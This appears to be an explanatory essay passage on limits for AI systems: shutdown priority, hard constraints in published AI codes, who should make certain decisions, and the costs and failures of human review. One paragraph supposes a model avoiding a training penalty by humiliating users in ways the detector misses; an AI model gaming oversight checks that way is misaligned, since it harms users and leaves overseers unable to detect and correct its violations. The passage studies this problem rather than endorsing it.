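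They acknowledge that most moral rules are harder to put first than a shutdown instruction. An agent that gave lexical priority to "do not kill" might never drive, like the company with the parked vans. A shutdown instruction is clearer, and engineers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by keeping a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. But their model treats obedience as something the agent can simply choose. If the agent might mishear the instruction, lexical priority would require it to keep checking its microphone as long as each check made obedience slightly more likely.

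Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also includes a short list of absolute limits, or "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These restrict what Claude does rather than giving it goals, so Claude must not help with a biological attack but does not have to do whatever would prevent one. It can therefore always satisfy every hard constraint at once by refusing, which avoids the difficulty of the van with no brakes. Claude is also supposed to keep to a hard constraint even if doing so leads developers to retrain it to break one later. These rules would therefore count as genuine constraints under Tarsney's test.

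The hard constraints apply when Claude knows it would be doing something forbidden or thinks this quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude uses its overall judgement. This risk threshold has no number, so it does not determine what Claude should do about two requests that each seem just safe enough. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The online version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* also warns that training is difficult and Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

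*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its own models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Read strictly, this gives human control lexical priority, since no number of completed tasks would justify resisting it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft is evidence only of what the company wants its models to do.

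To train a model to respect a limit, developers need a way to detect violations. Suppose they penalise the model whenever a second program detects that it has humiliated a user. The model can avoid the penalty by treating users with respect, or by humiliating them in ways the program misses. The detector's accuracy therefore limits how well the constraint works, just as a judge's accuracy limits how well a reward works.

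### Decisions that machines may not take

Another kind of limit concerns who decides. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that we should not give computers some tasks, such as the work of judges and psychiatrists, even if they could do them. The AI researcher John McCarthy had asked him what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question was obscene, because being judged or comforted by another human matters apart from what that person knows. If he was right, greater accuracy would not be a reason to replace judges with a sentencing program.

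In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang would give machines a larger role. She points out that algorithms already choose the news people see and decide who qualifies for a mortgage, and she doubts that any government could restrict machines to giving advice. She proposes that designers make machines recognise hard choices, meaning those between options on a par, and put a person in the loop. She thinks a machine may in principle toss a coin when the facts are unknown, the options incomparable or the concepts vague, but not when the options are on a par.

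Ruth Chang's reason is that people can commit themselves to one of the options. In an interview with *Cherwell*, the Oxford student newspaper, she explains that someone who commits to becoming a philosopher gains a reason to be one rather than a lawyer. She compares a machine that makes such choices for us to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career might be a good one, but the child would not have made it their own.

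This argument is stronger for careers than for public policy. An official who commits to one rule for allocating organs does so for patients who may not share that commitment, so the patients need another reason to accept the result, such as a fair vote. The proposal also requires a machine that can distinguish hard choices from easy ones, and Wang argues that the standard designs cannot do this.

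European law reserves some decisions for people on different grounds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by other laws, but under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The law protects people's ability to challenge a decision whether or not creditworthiness can be measured, and they might want to do so even if the score were accurate.

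Governments have found it harder to agree to reserve decisions to kill for people. On 21 November 2026, countries at UN-backed talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The final agreement committed no one to binding rules. Any of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention governing the talks can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. That article's headline gives a common argument for such rules, that someone must answer for a wrongful death. The argument would still apply if a machine identified its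 targets more accurately than soldiers do.

### What human review costs

Human review is expensive. Suppose a company's system makes a million decisions a day and refers 2% of them to people. If each of these 20,000 cases takes ten minutes, the company needs about 417 reviewers working eight hours a day. If it allows one minute per case, it needs only 42, but they may not have time to read each file. Chang concedes that redesigning AI systems to recognise hard choices would be expensive too.

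People may also make worse decisions than a machine. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would miss their court dates. They estimated that following the algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in missed dates. The judges may have cared about things the comparison left out, such as what jail would do to a defendant's family. But anyone who reserves bail decisions for judges has to justify the extra jailing to the people jailed. A better measure of risk would weaken the case for judges if they keep the decision only because nobody can yet measure risk well, but not if defendants are owed a hearing before another person.

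A person can approve a machine's decisions without examining them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green warned that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because an official has signed off on its output. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to reduce this danger by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems can override them and know about the tendency to trust a machine too much.

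A high approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the machine is usually right. An agency could test the reviewers by secretly adding 50 cases with known mistakes to their work. If they caught only 10, they would probably be missing about four in five real mistakes of the same kind. This test works for a miscalculated benefit or a mistaken identity, but not for hard choices of the kind Chang describes, because neither option is a mistake.
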